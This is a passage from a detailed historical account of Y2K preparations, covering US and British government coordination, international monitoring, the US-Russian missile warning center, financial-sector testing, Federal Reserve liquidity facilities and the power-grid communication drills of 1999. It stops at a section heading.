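The government had good reasons to rely on persuasion. An executive order could direct federal agencies, but not companies or foreign governments. New regulation would have required an act of Congress, detailed rules and time for companies to comply, and fewer than 23 months remained when Clinton signed the order. The law limiting Y2K lawsuits did not pass until July 1999. A general rule would also have had to suit both a bank's payroll and a factory's pumps. Most large companies already had a strong reason to repair their own systems, but they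 often lacked information about other organizations' systems. Regulators of banks, stockbrokers and nuclear plants could also put pressure on companies using powers they already had.

Congress contributed publicity and money as well as legal protection. Its committees held more than 100 hearings on Y2K within four years, questioning hospitals, utilities and securities firms as well as federal agencies. In the summer of 1998, some House subcommittees moved agencies' ordinary Y2K requests into a proposed emergency fund, and members then argued over whether to cut other spending to pay for it. Koskinen warned that some agencies might miss their deadlines if they did not have the money by 1 October. Congress approved the $3.35 billion fund that year. According to figures from Nunno, OMB had released about four-fifths of it by early April 1999, leaving $626 million.

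### Britain's divided responsibility

In January 1998 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said that one minister was coordinating the civil service, a group under another minister was looking after the national infrastructure, and each secretary of state was responsible for his or her own department (Hansard, 1998).

Anderson complained that the government had "visibly passed around" overall responsibility. After the 1997 election, it went to a junior minister who mainly handled small business and was also preparing a law on cryptography. The civil servant in charge ran an "Electronic Commerce Bill and Millennium Bug Department" and, in Anderson's account, spent most of his time on cryptography. In 1998 the job passed to the Leader of the House of Commons, Margaret Beckett, who Anderson thought had almost no civil service support. His sources blamed the Treasury, which they said did not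 believe in the problem and would not let departments spend enough on it.

The Independent reported criticism from Robin Guenier, of the awareness body Taskforce 2000, and wrote that ministers were "passing the buck" and had left the job of warning business to "one man and his cat".

The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) gives a much more favourable account, describing a Cabinet Office team that set the agenda for Beckett's ministerial group and pursued departments that fell behind. Beckett presented this review to Parliament herself, so it is not a neutral source. But *The Millennium Threat* (1999), from the independent National Audit Office, also describes the Cabinet Office as supporting the ministers and leading the coordination. Anderson's criticism therefore fits 1997 and early 1998 better than the end of 1999, when he published it. Some departments did find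 the division of work between committees confusing, according to the government's own review.

Britain's most distinctive contribution was Action 2000, an arm's-length company sponsored by the government. It began by alerting small businesses to the date problem and later ran the National Infrastructure Forum, which brought together the providers of essential services. Consultants from Ernst & Young first mapped what those services depended on, and found 58 main processes and more than 1,000 subsidiary ones.

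Each sector had a "responsible body", often its regulator, which arranged an independent assessment. Action 2000 published the results as colours. The target was blue, which meant the assessors had found no risk of material disruption. For the water industry, engineers read project documents, questioned staff and watched tests. They rated every company amber in October 1998 and blue by June 1999.

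Like Koskinen, Action 2000 could not order a company to do anything. But it could publicly name companies that fell behind, and members of the forum knew it would. The independent assessments were also stronger evidence than the trade association surveys that the American council relied on heavily. Action 2000's independence sometimes led to clashes with government departments. According to Anderson, when it advised people to store a few weeks' supplies, government press officers immediately contradicted it.

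### Linking the national coordinators

In *What Happened to Y2K?* (Office of International Information Programs, 2000), Koskinen said that probably half of the roughly 120 countries at the UN meeting in December 1998 were not sure what the problem was. At the next meeting, in June 1999, 173 countries took part, and all their delegates knew they had some Y2K work to do.

Between the two meetings, the coordinators gained an office in Washington, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (IY2KCC). About every ten days it emailed a bulletin to more than 400 people in over 170 countries, and it counted 45 conferences in eight regions as part of the effort, but it did not repair computers. The center was never formally part of the UN or the World Bank, but it could approach governments in their name without waiting for the two institutions' official procedures. Late in 1999, its staff and partners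 took to "pushing on any open door" and did not ask again where they met little interest.

The most useful information for a late starter was a list of what it could ignore. Koskinen's favourite example was lifts. Engineers had expected them to fail but found no problem after about a year of testing. In 1999 the US chemical industry's association and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure listing the control systems at risk in a chemical plant and explaining how to fix them.

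Richer countries gave poorer ones more than $100 million in direct assistance, and the World Bank lent another $169 million. Together, that is about 0.13% of the $200 billion that the IY2KCC estimated private organisations had spent. The IY2KCC judged the government money sufficient because critical systems kept working. But Koskinen noted that power and telephone systems in many developing countries were analog and needed little repair, so the good result does not prove that the aid was enough for countries that did depend on computers.

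### How a report reached the White House podium

The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion needed a much larger staff to watch the rollover. Clinton created the Council's Information Coordination Center (ICC) through the White House's *Amendment to Executive Order 13073, Year 2000 Conversion* (1999) on 14 June 1999, six and a half months before the date change. The Council had announced in April that Peter Kind would run it. The Senate committee criticised the late start and noted problems with the reporting software in a December exercise. About 175 to 200 people eventually staffed the centre, including officials on loan from other agencies and contractors who ran the data systems. Nextgov reported that the centre worked around the clock from 30 December to 3 January.

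Suppose that a control computer at a local power company failed on 1 January. GAO described the route that news of it would take:

1. The company told the North American Electric Reliability Council, one of 11 private bodies that served as National Information Centers for their industries. Its representatives sat with federal officials in the Department of Energy's emergency centre, where they worked out the effect on supply.
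2. The Reliability Council entered the company's status in a shared reporting system. Green meant normal service, yellow meant reduced service or capacity, and red meant a significant reduction. The organisation filing the report chose the colour.
3. At the ICC, the officials covering energy read the entry, compared it with news reports and telephoned for details if it looked important.
4. They sent a summary to Koskinen, who told reporters about it at one of his regular briefings.

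Organisations had to report twice a day from 28 December to 7 January, and again whenever their status changed significantly. They had to include any incident that affected service, whether or not a date had caused it, so they did not have to diagnose a fault before reporting it.

News about towns' water plants and emergency telephone lines went through state governments and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). About 750 towns and other local bodies in 37 states and territories filed their own reports. FEMA assigned about 800 employees to the rollover, and for the first time emergency managers in all 50 states were on duty at the same time before an expected disaster.

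The ICC left others to direct repairs and make decisions, but many of its staff were senior enough to reach those people. ICC staff also investigated rumours. When a website reported a fault in a hospital's dispensing system, a health official at the ICC asked the Food and Drug Administration to look into it, and the report turned out to be false.

Foreign governments used a similar system, the IY2KCC's Global Status Watch. National coordinators from 159 countries filled in a standard form on the state of their energy, telecommunications, water and other services. American embassies sent separate reports to the State Department. Koskinen called these users' reports, because embassy staff could see whether the lights were on but could not ask every local power company about its computers.

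### Midnight in New Zealand

New Zealand was the first industrialised country to enter 2000, 13 hours before Greenwich and 18 hours before New York. The planners of the Global Status Watch hoped other countries could use the delay to deal with any failure that appeared in New Zealand first, according to *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000*, which gives the gap with the American east coast as 17 hours.

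If a type of telephone exchange had failed at midnight in Auckland, an American company with the same model would have had eighteen hours to call in technicians, warn its customers and prepare to restart the equipment, though not enough time to rewrite a faulty program. An uneventful midnight in New Zealand was also useful because it showed that the equipment there could keep working through the date change.

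Watching New Zealand pass midnight gave no early warning of faults in systems that kept Greenwich Mean Time, because those systems reached 2000 at the same instant everywhere. Several American systems failed at that moment, 7 p.m. in Washington. The Pentagon lost the use of a ground station that processed data from intelligence satellites, and equipment that warns of dangerous winds stopped working at eight airports.

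Because 1 January 2000 was a Saturday, there was extra time to test systems before most offices reopened on Monday. Major banks and stock exchanges spent the weekend on final tests, and federal agencies tried out their systems.

### Americans and Russians at the same screens

A false report of a missile launch would have left no time for any of this. Leaders in the United States and Russia had only 6 to 10 minutes to decide whether to retaliate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000). Experts worried that a date fault in a satellite, a radar or the computers behind them could look like an attack, not that missiles would launch themselves. In January 1995, Russian radar operators had mistaken a research rocket launched from Norway for an American missile. The newspaper reported that President Yeltsin came within eight minutes of ordering a counterattack.

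Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to build a permanent joint warning centre in Russia, but it could not be ready before 2000. The United States therefore proposed a temporary one (Garamone, 1999, *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*). Russia accepted, then stopped planning when NATO bombed Yugoslavia in spring 1999. The two countries' defence ministers signed an agreement on 13 September, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia support joint warning center* (1999). The Arms Control Association reported that staff finished testing the centre in late November and expected 18 Russian officers on 21 December.

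The Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability, at an air force base in Colorado Springs, cost $4.5 million. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American translators, with a secure telephone line to Moscow. If anyone launched a missile with a range of at least 500 kilometres, the crew would share seven facts about it, including when and where it took off, which way it was heading and where it would land. Before midnight on New Year's Eve, the crew saw Russia fire three Scud missiles at Chechnya, but these flew less than 500 kilometres.

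The centre was a much better safeguard against Russian faults than against American ones, because all its electronic data came from the American warning system. Russia would not contribute its own data, and some analysts thought Moscow wanted to hide how far its network had decayed. If a Russian radar had shown an attack that was not there, the officers in Colorado could have told Moscow that American sensors had detected nothing. But if the American system had produced the false alarm, everyone in the room would have seen the same wrong picture, and only a telephone call from Moscow could have corrected it.

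In June 2000 the two countries agreed to build a permanent centre near Moscow on the same model. They expected to finish it within a year for $7 million, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000), but it never opened.

### Faults that the monitors missed

On 3 January, the IY2KCC's director, Bruce McConnell, announced that there were still no reports of serious disruption anywhere, only "localized glitches" (Office of International Information Programs, *McConnell on Global Effects of Y2K*). He was right about the lack of serious disruption, but the monitoring was a much less reliable record of the glitches.

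The Senate committee found that 32 countries, a fifth of those taking part, had reported no incidents on the Global Status Watch even though reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries. They included Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Germany and Norway. The committee had not been able to verify the news stories, but the British government's Millennium Centre confirmed at least one fault in Britain. Card readers that looked four days ahead began to fail in the last days of December, affecting about 5% of bank-supplied terminals. Shops had largely overcome the fault by 30 December, which may be why Britain did not report it.

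These countries may have been reporting honestly. The form concentrated on problems that reduced a service, so a country whose engineers had fixed a fault in an hour could fairly report that all was normal. Other countries volunteered much smaller problems. Grenada mentioned that its customs service was using a manual system until new software arrived. Kazakhstan reported that workers at a power station had been running one process by hand since 1 January, with 250 devices to control at each power unit, but did not report any loss of service. Because countries had different thresholds for reporting a problem, nobody could compare their totals.

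The American figures had the same weakness. The ICC's director encouraged organisations to describe minor faults in a space for remarks, but some wrote a great deal there and others wrote nothing. The government could not make private companies report, and they had little reason to disclose a fault that customers had not noticed. Koskinen said on 3 January that some of them were probably having "computer glitches and not reporting it to us".

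Monitoring that checked only whether services were working also missed some errors. Card companies told regulators on 6 January that shops using outdated software had made more than 470,000 duplicate charges to customers. The shops had been open and the payments had gone through, so nothing had looked wrong. The ICC ended full operations the next day.

A national power failure would have been impossible to conceal, and the monitors would surely have noticed it, so their reports are good evidence that nothing of that size happened. It is hard to infer from those reports how many date faults remained in the world's computers, so a low count of reported incidents should carry little weight in arguments about whether the repairs were necessary.

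### After the date change

The ICC planned to return to full operation for the leap day. The President's Council published its final report on 29 March 2000, according to The IT Law Wiki, two days before it closed. Officials hoped to use what they had built to defend against deliberate computer attacks, which threatened many of the same industries.

Some of the Y2K coordination carried over into infrastructure protection. Companies in several sectors were setting up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers to exchange warnings about threats and weaknesses, and by mid-June 2000 finance and telecommunications each had one. The White House official in charge of infrastructure protection told GAO that the government was using the same kind of partnership as it had for Y2K. Y2K gave officials and companies practice in working together, but it did not create the policy, since Clinton had ordered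 work on infrastructure protection in May 1998. Members of Congress also proposed a law on sharing security information, modelled on the 1998 disclosure act, and FEMA considered reusing the ICC's reporting system for other disasters.

Nobody took over Koskinen's role as the one person responsible for a single problem with a fixed date. The Senate committee counted 15 agencies with money for infrastructure protection, overseen by nine congressional committees. In Britain, companies urged the government to keep Ernst & Young's map of essential services, but the government's own review warned that the map would go out of date unless someone maintained it.

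## Finance: joint testing, bank examinations and emergency cash

Unlike John Koskinen's council, financial regulators could send examiners into a private firm, order it to improve and, as a last resort, close it. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged that finance was ahead of almost every other industry in repairs and testing, and credited early attention and close oversight.

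Finance also had more opportunities for date errors, because loan interest, mortgage payments and bond prices all depend on the number of days between two dates. An early failure showed how one supplier's error could reach its customers. In January 1999 a company that supplied data to fund managers was still using old software that read a 9 as the end of a file. Its tables left out the January figures and gave a wrong value for the S&P 500 share index, and some customers did not hear about the problem for three weeks.

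Financial firms also depend on one another every day. In a report to Congress on the securities industry, the SEC (1999) gave the example of a firm that could not process payment in January 2000 for a trade made in December 1999. The other party to the trade would go unpaid even if its own software worked perfectly. The Department of Commerce expected regulated industries to try to fix every fault, because they could pass on the cost and a long failure would do so much harm to others.

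### What examiners found

Several federal agencies supervise American banks and issue joint guidance through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council. In June 1996 the council urged banks to list their core computer functions and decide which to repair first, so that they would be testing their most important systems by the end of 1998. It issued more detailed guidance in May and December 1997. Examiners then visited banks, compared their progress with these milestones, and rated it satisfactory, needing improvement or unsatisfactory.

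The SEC's examiners did similar work at investment advisers and at transfer agents, the firms that record who owns a company's shares.

| Period | Institutions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 1998 | Savings institutions | Just under 22% needed improvement; about 1% unsatisfactory |
| 1998 | Investment advisers, funds and related firms (4,402 reviews) | 136 cited for late repair or test schedules |
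| 1998 | Transfer agents (101 reviews) | 3 cited for the same reason |
| By February 1999 | Institutions examined by four federal bank regulators | About 95% satisfactory; under 1% unsatisfactory |

The share of banks rated less than satisfactory seems to have fallen from more than a fifth to about a twentieth in a year. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers only savings institutions. Credit unions, which were mostly small, did slightly worse than banks.

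Most weak institutions improved without a formal order. In one exception, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued cease-and-desist orders against Putnam-Greene Financial Corporation for inadequate preparation. Two transfer agents gave up their registrations after SEC examinations. The law kept bank ratings confidential but required regulators to publish formal orders, so a depositor could learn that a bank was in serious trouble but not that it was behind on its preparations.

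The regulators also dealt with companies that served many banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Agencies, First Data Agree on Y2K Readiness Deadlines* (1999), the data processor First Data agreed in March 1999 to finish testing the last of its six systems for processing merchants' transactions by 30 June. A fault in such a system could have affected every bank that used it, and the banks could not have repaired it themselves.

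### Wall Street rehearses the rollover

An examiner could check one firm at a time, but a trade passes through several, so the firms had to test their systems together with the clocks set forward. In July 1998, 28 securities firms and 13 exchanges held a rehearsal for such a test. Tech Monitor reported that about 90% of the transactions succeeded and that less than 1% failed because of Y2K faults.

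The full "street-wide" test followed in March and April 1999. Almost 400 firms and other organisations took part, including the exchanges and 62 families of mutual funds, and many of them were required to. In *Notice to Members 99-13* (1999), NASD, the body that regulated stockbrokers, made the test compulsory for member firms that cleared an average of at least 30 trades a day, and threatened to discipline any that failed to take part.

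On four Saturdays, the participants set their systems to 29, 30 and 31 December 1999 and then to 3 January 2000. American share trades at that time settled three business days after they were made, so these dates let the participants follow a trade across the rollover, from the deal on Wednesday, 29 December to settlement on Monday, 3 January.

Volunteers from the industry had written scripts listing the orders each firm should enter. A firm might enter an order to buy shares from a "buddy firm" that had instructions to sell them. The exchange executed the trade, and a clearing organisation compared the two firms' records and calculated what each owed. At settlement, the buyer received the shares and the seller received the money. On two more weekends, the participants tested mutual funds on a simulated 4 January and the expiry of share options on 22 January.

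Over the four main days, the test produced more than 260,000 successful results and 6,868 unsuccessful ones. Most failures came from mistakes such as typing errors. The organisers found only four Y2K faults, which affected roughly 50 results, or about 0.02%. ESJ's *Word from the Street* (1999) describes reports that printed the year as 1900 and trade-processing routines that left it blank. None of the four faults appeared on the simulated 3 January, and the firms soon fixed them all.

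The test cost more than $100 million, according to an April announcement by the SEC (1999), or over $25 million for each fault. Few faults should have remained, because firms had already repaired their systems and tested their connections in pairs. Finding faults would not have justified the expense on its own, but the test also gave firms evidence about one another's systems that no supplier's letter could provide. The expense was a small part of the industry's total Y2K spending, which the SEC put at about $5 billion.

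The low error rate applies to the larger firms and to the kinds of trade in the scripts. A separate test of the New York Stock Exchange's bond-trading system in February, in which only 29 firms took part, had found two Y2K faults. Many smaller firms relied on "proxy" tests, in which a service provider tested the software its customers shared. One good proxy test could cover hundreds of firms, but a fault it missed would have affected all of them.

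### Payments between countries

Banks also had to check that they could pay one another across borders. On 12 and 13 June 1999 the New York Clearing House, which settles payments between banks, ran a test that simulated 3 and 4 January 2000, the first two business days of the year. IT World Canada's *Banks emerge unscathed from Y2K test* lists banks from the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Australia and Hong Kong among the participants. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Participation of the Hong Kong Banking Sector in Year 2000 Global Payments Systems Test* (1999) reports that banks in Hong Kong exchanged test payments with ten countries.

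The European Central Bank (ECB) held another demonstration of its payment system in September and found no Y2K problems. An unrelated technical fault kept one country from taking part, but that country had already passed the June test.

Two international groups supported this work. One was the Joint Year 2000 Council, which regulators of banks, payment systems, insurers and securities markets founded after an April 1998 meeting at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Swiss-based institution that serves central banks. The council wrote guidance on testing and contingency plans, held regional meetings, and kept a worldwide list of officials to call, but it did not certify anyone's systems. In their statement from the April meeting, the regulators said that only the private sector could ensure that its software was ready (BIS, 1998).

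The Global 2000 Coordinating Group, which represented financial firms, surveyed the readiness of individual countries. American Banker's *Y2K Survey Raises Fears About Poor Countries* reports that the group wanted governments to disclose more about essential services and to announce their public holidays around the New Year. The group also developed a standard way for firms to describe their preparations. Australia's financial regulator encouraged institutions to treat this standard as the minimum, according to the Treasurer of Australia's *Year 2000 Preparedness in the Australian Financial Sector*.

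Such information was scarce in 1998, so people often used spending as a substitute. A witness told the Senate that 49 Japanese banks planned to spend a combined $249 million, while the American bank Citicorp alone planned $600 million. Budgets were a poor measure of readiness, however, and GAO found in 1999 that foreign firms expected to finish only three to six months after American ones.

### Extra banknotes and emergency loans

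A bank with perfect software could still run out of money if enough people feared that it would fail. Depositors might all withdraw cash in the last week of December, or other banks might refuse to lend until January. Fear would then cause a correlated failure, and repairing more code would not remove the fear. Alan Greenspan of the Federal Reserve warned in October 1999 against "fear-induced" economic reactions, in remarks reproduced by the research firm Wrightson.

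The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, first made sure banks would have enough cash. It expected the average household to withdraw $500, or $50 billion across about 100 million households. It planned to increase the currency in circulation or in its vaults by about 14% by the end of 1999. Banks also told depositors that their money was safe. The International Y2K Cooperation Center knew of at least one bank worldwide that ran out of cash and closed for a day.

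Lending between institutions was harder to protect. A bank could test its own systems but could not be sure about everyone else's, so the safest course was to lend less around the New Year. *The Federal Reserve's Contingency Financing Plan for the Century Date Change* (Drossos and Hilton, New York Fed, 2000) explains that this caution could have caused the breakdown banks were trying to avoid.

The worry was visible in interest rates. On 28 September 1999, banks charged each other 0.13 percentage points more for a three-month loan than for a one-month loan. The next day the difference rose to 0.68 points, because a new three-month loan would be repaid around the rollover.

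The Fed responded with the Century Date Change Special Liquidity Facility, which lent to banks from 1 October 1999 to 7 April 2000. *United States: Y2K Special Liquidity Facility*, a case study from the Yale Program on Financial Stability, describes its terms. Banks had to provide collateral but, unlike with the Fed's ordinary loans, did not have to show that they had tried to borrow elsewhere. They paid interest at 1.5 percentage points above the Fed's target for the federal funds rate, the rate banks charge one another for overnight loans.

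About 70% of the comments on the proposal asked for a smaller margin. The Fed refused because banks might then have relied on the facility instead of making their own arrangements. The Department of Commerce called this danger "moral hazard", meaning that protection against a failure can weaken the incentive to prevent it.

Borrowing peaked at $1.2 billion on 30 December. Some banks needed the money for longer than a night, and on 14 occasions a bank borrowed for more than ten days in a row. In 2003 the Fed adopted similar terms for its ordinary lending to banks, with a higher rate and no requirement to try other lenders first.

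### Options on a loan

Only banks could use the facility, and they would not promise to pass the Fed's emergency money on to securities dealers. Dealers finance their large holdings of government bonds with overnight repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, the dealer sells bonds and agrees to buy them back the next day at a slightly higher price, in effect borrowing against them.

The Fed therefore auctioned options to the dealers. Each option let its holder borrow $50 million overnight from the Fed at a rate 1.5 percentage points above the federal funds target. The Fed sold the options in three sets, each covering a different week. The most popular set covered 30 December to 5 January.

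Suppose a dealer bought one of these at the first auction, on 20 October. The price was 0.10% a year on $50 million, which is about $139 a night or $972 for the seven nights. At the end of December the federal funds target was 5.5%, so the strike rate was 5.5% + 1.5% = 7%. What the dealer did on 30 December would depend on the rate that other lenders were asking:

| Market rate | Cost of $50 million overnight in the market | Cost from the Fed at 7% | Dealer's choice |
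|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | $7,639 | $9,722 | Borrow in the market |
| 12% | $16,667 | $9,722 | Use the option and save about $6,900 |

The dealer had to decide by 10 a.m. whether to exercise the option. In the rollover week it could wait until 11:30, but it would then pay 2.5 percentage points above the target rate, or 8%. If nobody else would lend at any price, the option would be worth far more than the table shows, because it could keep the dealer from defaulting.

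The Fed deliberately set a high strike rate. *Y2K Options and the Liquidity Premium in Treasury Bond Markets* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2006) reports that in the eight years from 1991, overnight repo rates had never been more than 1.45 percentage points above the target. The options would pay off only if borrowing became more expensive, relative to the target, than on any day in that period.

Dealers still wanted the options, and the price for the rollover week rose to 0.16% on 3 November. The Fed increased the amounts on offer and added two auctions to the five it had planned. By the last auction, on 1 December, the price had fallen to 0.02%. In total, the Fed sold options on $481 billion of loans for about $6 million. The options covered three separate weeks, so dealers could have borrowed at most $223 billion on any one night. They borrowed nothing, because repo rates never came near the strike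 rate.

### Did the insurance work?

The Fed had hoped the options would go unused. YPFS's *United States: Y2K Standby Financing Facility* reports that members of the Fed's policy committee said in August 1999 that it would be a sign of success if few dealers used them. A promise to lend calms people only if they know about it and believe it, whereas a software repair works even if nobody knows about it. The Fed could also lend to whichever dealer ran short without first finding the faults. But no loan could correct a wrong balance or recover a lost trade, so lending was useful only alongside the repairs.

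Sundaresan and Wang looked for signs of investors' fear in the prices of US government bonds. Investors accept a slightly lower return on newly issued bonds than on similar older ones because the new bonds are easier to sell. This difference in return, called a "liquidity premium", tends to grow when investors worry about getting cash quickly.

The premium fell in the second half of 1999, and its movements followed the price of the options. A statistical model based on bond auctions, bond supply and companies' borrowing costs explained 37% of the premium's variation. Adding the size of the interest-rate jump implied by option prices raised this to 66%. The paper concludes that the Fed's action eased dealers' fears and helped to lower the premium.

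The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. There were only seven auctions, so the measure had to be estimated for the days between them and was held constant before the first and after the last. The measure therefore mostly reflects a decline during six weeks in October and November, when good news about repairs could also have calmed investors. Drossos and Hilton reported that many dealers found the options reassuring, but they too could not separate the options' effect from that of the Fed's other actions.

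The market for loans without collateral was less calm. Between 30 November and 27 December, the gap between the one-month interest rates paid by non-financial companies and by the US government rose from 0.32 to 1.16 percentage points. Sundaresan and Wang point out that the options did not help these borrowers. Even so, American Banker's *Banks Report Smooth Y2K Conversion* (2000) quotes a Fed governor who had seen "no significant trouble at all" over the rollover weekend.

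Some critics have blamed the Fed's Y2K money for the final rise in technology shares, which peaked in March 2000. The special programs could have added very little, since banks borrowed at most $1.2 billion and dealers never used their options. The Fed lent much more through ordinary repos in late 1999. Part of that only replaced money banks had lost as customers withdrew cash, but the federal funds rate was slightly below its target around the New Year, so banks may briefly have had more money than they needed. The Fed also raised its target in November 1999 and February 2000, which should have restrained share prices. An indirect effect is harder to rule out, because the options were meant to make investors less cautious and some may have bought shares as a result.

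## Electricity and telephone networks

Every bank and exchange in those tests needed electricity and telephone lines, and the power and telephone industries also needed each other. Power companies can't store electricity in large quantities, so they have to generate it at the moment customers use it. In 1999, operators in 136 control areas across North America kept supply and demand in balance using readings from power plants and substations. Most of this data travelled over the power companies' own links, but a good deal went over telephone companies' lines. In the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Senate Hearing 106-44* (1999), David Swanson of the Edison Electric Institute, a trade association for utilities, said that a company without these readings would be "flying blind".

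Telephone exchanges run on electricity, but they have batteries and generators for power cuts. Substations have batteries that last several hours, so a short failure in one industry need not disable the other. But a long blackout could cut off telephone service when operators needed it to restart the grid.

A fault could also spread from one power company to another. Most of North America is on one of three grids, and all the generators on a grid operate together like a single machine. In its February 1999 report, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem warned that the loss of a power plant in Maine could affect Florida. A company that had repaired all its systems might therefore still lose power because a neighbour had not repaired its own. The industry had formed the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968, after a spreading blackout left almost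 30 million people without electricity.

### Which equipment used dates

By late 1998, utilities had tested enough equipment to know roughly where the risk was. The table draws on NERC's report for the last quarter of that year, reprinted by the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, except for the telephone entry, which comes from a September 1999 GAO report.

| Equipment | Where it used dates | Likely effect of a date fault |
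|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical relays | Nowhere | None |
| Digital relays and event recorders | Records of events | Wrong dates in the records |
| Control-center computers | Logs, displays and timed functions | Mostly wrong dates in logs and displays |
| Digital control systems in power plants | Timed control and protection functions | Mostly wrong date stamps, but possibly a shutdown |
| Telephone networks | Maintenance, billing and operators' displays | Errors in these functions; basic service unlikely to stop at once |

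A protective relay detects trouble, such as lightning striking a line, and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. Relays respond to electrical conditions rather than the date, and most utilities found none with a date fault that would interrupt power. Local distribution networks, which carry power the last few miles to customers, had little computer control.

The newest power plants were the most exposed, because one digital control system ran nearly everything from the fuel supply to the turbine. A few tests led engineers to think that an unrepaired control system might have locked up and shut down the generator. More than a dozen utilities changed the clocks on over 40 generating units while the units were producing power. No fully repaired unit shut down because of a date fault. Some companies then left the clocks running ahead, so those units had in effect already passed the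 rollover.

### A voluntary program with published figures

The Department of Energy had no authority to make power companies repair anything. In May 1998 it asked NERC to coordinate the industry's work and to provide written assurance by 1 July 1999 that critical systems were ready. NERC sent utilities a spreadsheet to fill in every month. It published the combined results and a list of the companies that had replied, but kept each company's answers confidential. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *News Digest* reported that NERC also planned to name the companies that did not take part.

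By the end of November, 194 of the 198 companies and agencies that ran the main power system had replied, along with 98% of local distributors. NERC thought the 1998 disclosure act had encouraged some of them to report. This is better evidence than most that the act helped, because participation had been much lower three months earlier, but pressure from NERC and the government had also increased.

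The first readiness figures showed that utilities had completed an average of 28% of repairs and testing in August 1998 and 44% by the end of November. The deadline was 31 May 1999. The Senate special committee thought the autumn figures did not justify NERC's optimistic summary. GAO noted that 46% of the main power companies expected to miss the 30 June readiness target, and that 16% did not expect to be ready until the last three months of 1999.

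NERC's staff telephoned many of the late companies and found that the figures made some of them look worse than they were. A typical company had one to five items left, often because it was waiting for a generator's next planned maintenance shutdown. Others had counted systems that were not needed to keep the power on. NERC told companies that it would accept a few justified exceptions, but would notify a company's chief executive if its program fell too far behind.

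Outside scrutiny led at least one utility to reschedule its Y2K repairs. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had planned to repair five fossil-fuel plants, about 26% of its capacity, in November and December 1999. After GAO pointed out the risk, the company moved the work at three of them to June.

In its final quarterly report, in August 1999, NERC said that over 99% of systems had been repaired and tested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Power Systems Ready for Y2K*. Power companies supplied these figures themselves, and GAO had not checked the earlier ones. GAO was also less sure than NERC about the smallest distributors. It found that about 73% of municipal distributors had not reported their status, perhaps because the smallest had received only a one-page questionnaire.

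### Testing telephone equipment together

A single call may pass through switches from several manufacturers and networks owned by several carriers. In an interoperability test, carriers and manufacturers connect their equipment, set the clocks forward and check that calls still go through. The Senate special committee reported in February 1999 that the first of these tests pointed to no significant problems. By then, carriers had tested more than 80% of the systems in the public network and considered them compliant. They expected 99% of access lines, the lines that connect customers to the network, to be ready by the autumn.

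The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone carriers, had an advisory council of industry representatives, the Network Reliability and Interoperability Council, to assess Y2K readiness and plan for failures. A group representing local carriers expected the networks to keep working (Gregson, 1999, *TELECOM NETWORKS SEEN NOT CATCHING MILLENNIUM BUG*).

These assurances were strongest for the big carriers. The largest companies owned most of the lines, so the industry could reach 99% readiness while many small carriers were still unready. North America had more than 1,400 telephone companies, and one large power company might depend on 40 or 50 of them. The Senate special committee admitted in its final report that outsiders knew even less about how much foreign networks relied on automation.

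Power companies wanted to test their own links end to end, but carriers usually could not take live circuits out of service, and there were far too many pairs of companies to test. NERC settled for a small number of joint demonstrations. It made the loss of telephone and data links its top priority in planning for failures, and decided that utilities should practise working without them.

### The drills of April and September 1999

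NERC asked utilities to plan for much worse trouble than it expected. According to GAO, its "probable" scenario included the loss of 10% to 15% of generation, all wired voice and data links, and some control-center functions. An operator could still run the grid by sending people to power plants and substations to read the meters and report by radio.

One regional operator, PJM Interconnection, tried this in December 1998 with satellite telephones that worked like walkie-talkies. The trial showed that staff needed to know which computer screens held the figures they had to report. They also needed to name the two ends of a line when reporting power flow, because a plus or minus sign was easy to misunderstand.

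The first industry-wide drill took place on 9 April, the 99th day of 1999, a date that some old programs might mistake for an end-of-file code. About 200 major utilities practised gathering information with backup equipment, without touching the power system. American Electric Power, which served 3 million customers in seven states, simulated a partial loss of telephone, microwave and fiber-optic links. AEP (1999) reported that 35 employees made about 80 calls by radio, cellular telephone and separate leased lines.

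The drill involved 2,000 utility staff and 22 regional security coordinators, who oversee the grid across company boundaries. NERC called it a success, but it also revealed many faults. *Testing backup communication systems between operators* (Donelan, 1999) reported them to internet engineers. Some of the emergency telephone numbers were wrong. Some radios did not cover their intended areas until someone moved their antennas, and a few backup systems did not work at all. Staff had little training on the equipment, some of which was newly installed. The backup channels also became congested, so utilities needed rules about whose messages should go first.

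The second drill, on the night of 8–9 September, was a dress rehearsal for New Year's Eve. It was much larger than the first and involved 15,000 employees from 400 to 500 utilities at more than 1,000 substations and power plants, according to Kentucky Living's *Passing The Y2k Test* (1999). From 10 p.m. to 2 a.m., crews stood by with two-way radios as if the main communications had failed. American Electric Power added 200 workers to its normal staff and ran ten scenarios. In one, the main control room lost its communications, and staff at a backup center took over and wrote down the incoming readings by hand.

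NERC summed up the September drill as "No problems reported". It presumably meant problems with the power supply, because Big Rivers Electric in Kentucky had to repair a noisy radio and AEP found communications problems. AEP planned to change some of its procedures before 31 December.

The drills could reveal problems that repairing code would not have fixed, such as a wrong telephone number or a crew that did not know how to use its radio. Radio congestion was even harder to find, because each radio might work perfectly when tested alone and become useless when everyone needed one at once. The drills were a weaker test of how people would cope with a surprise, because staff knew the date in advance and the failures were simulated.

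A drill also could not prove that the backup would survive a real date fault. American Electric Power had to ask its suppliers whether the backup equipment was ready. NERC recommended backup voice systems that would not fail in the same way as the main ones.

### Running the grid at midnight

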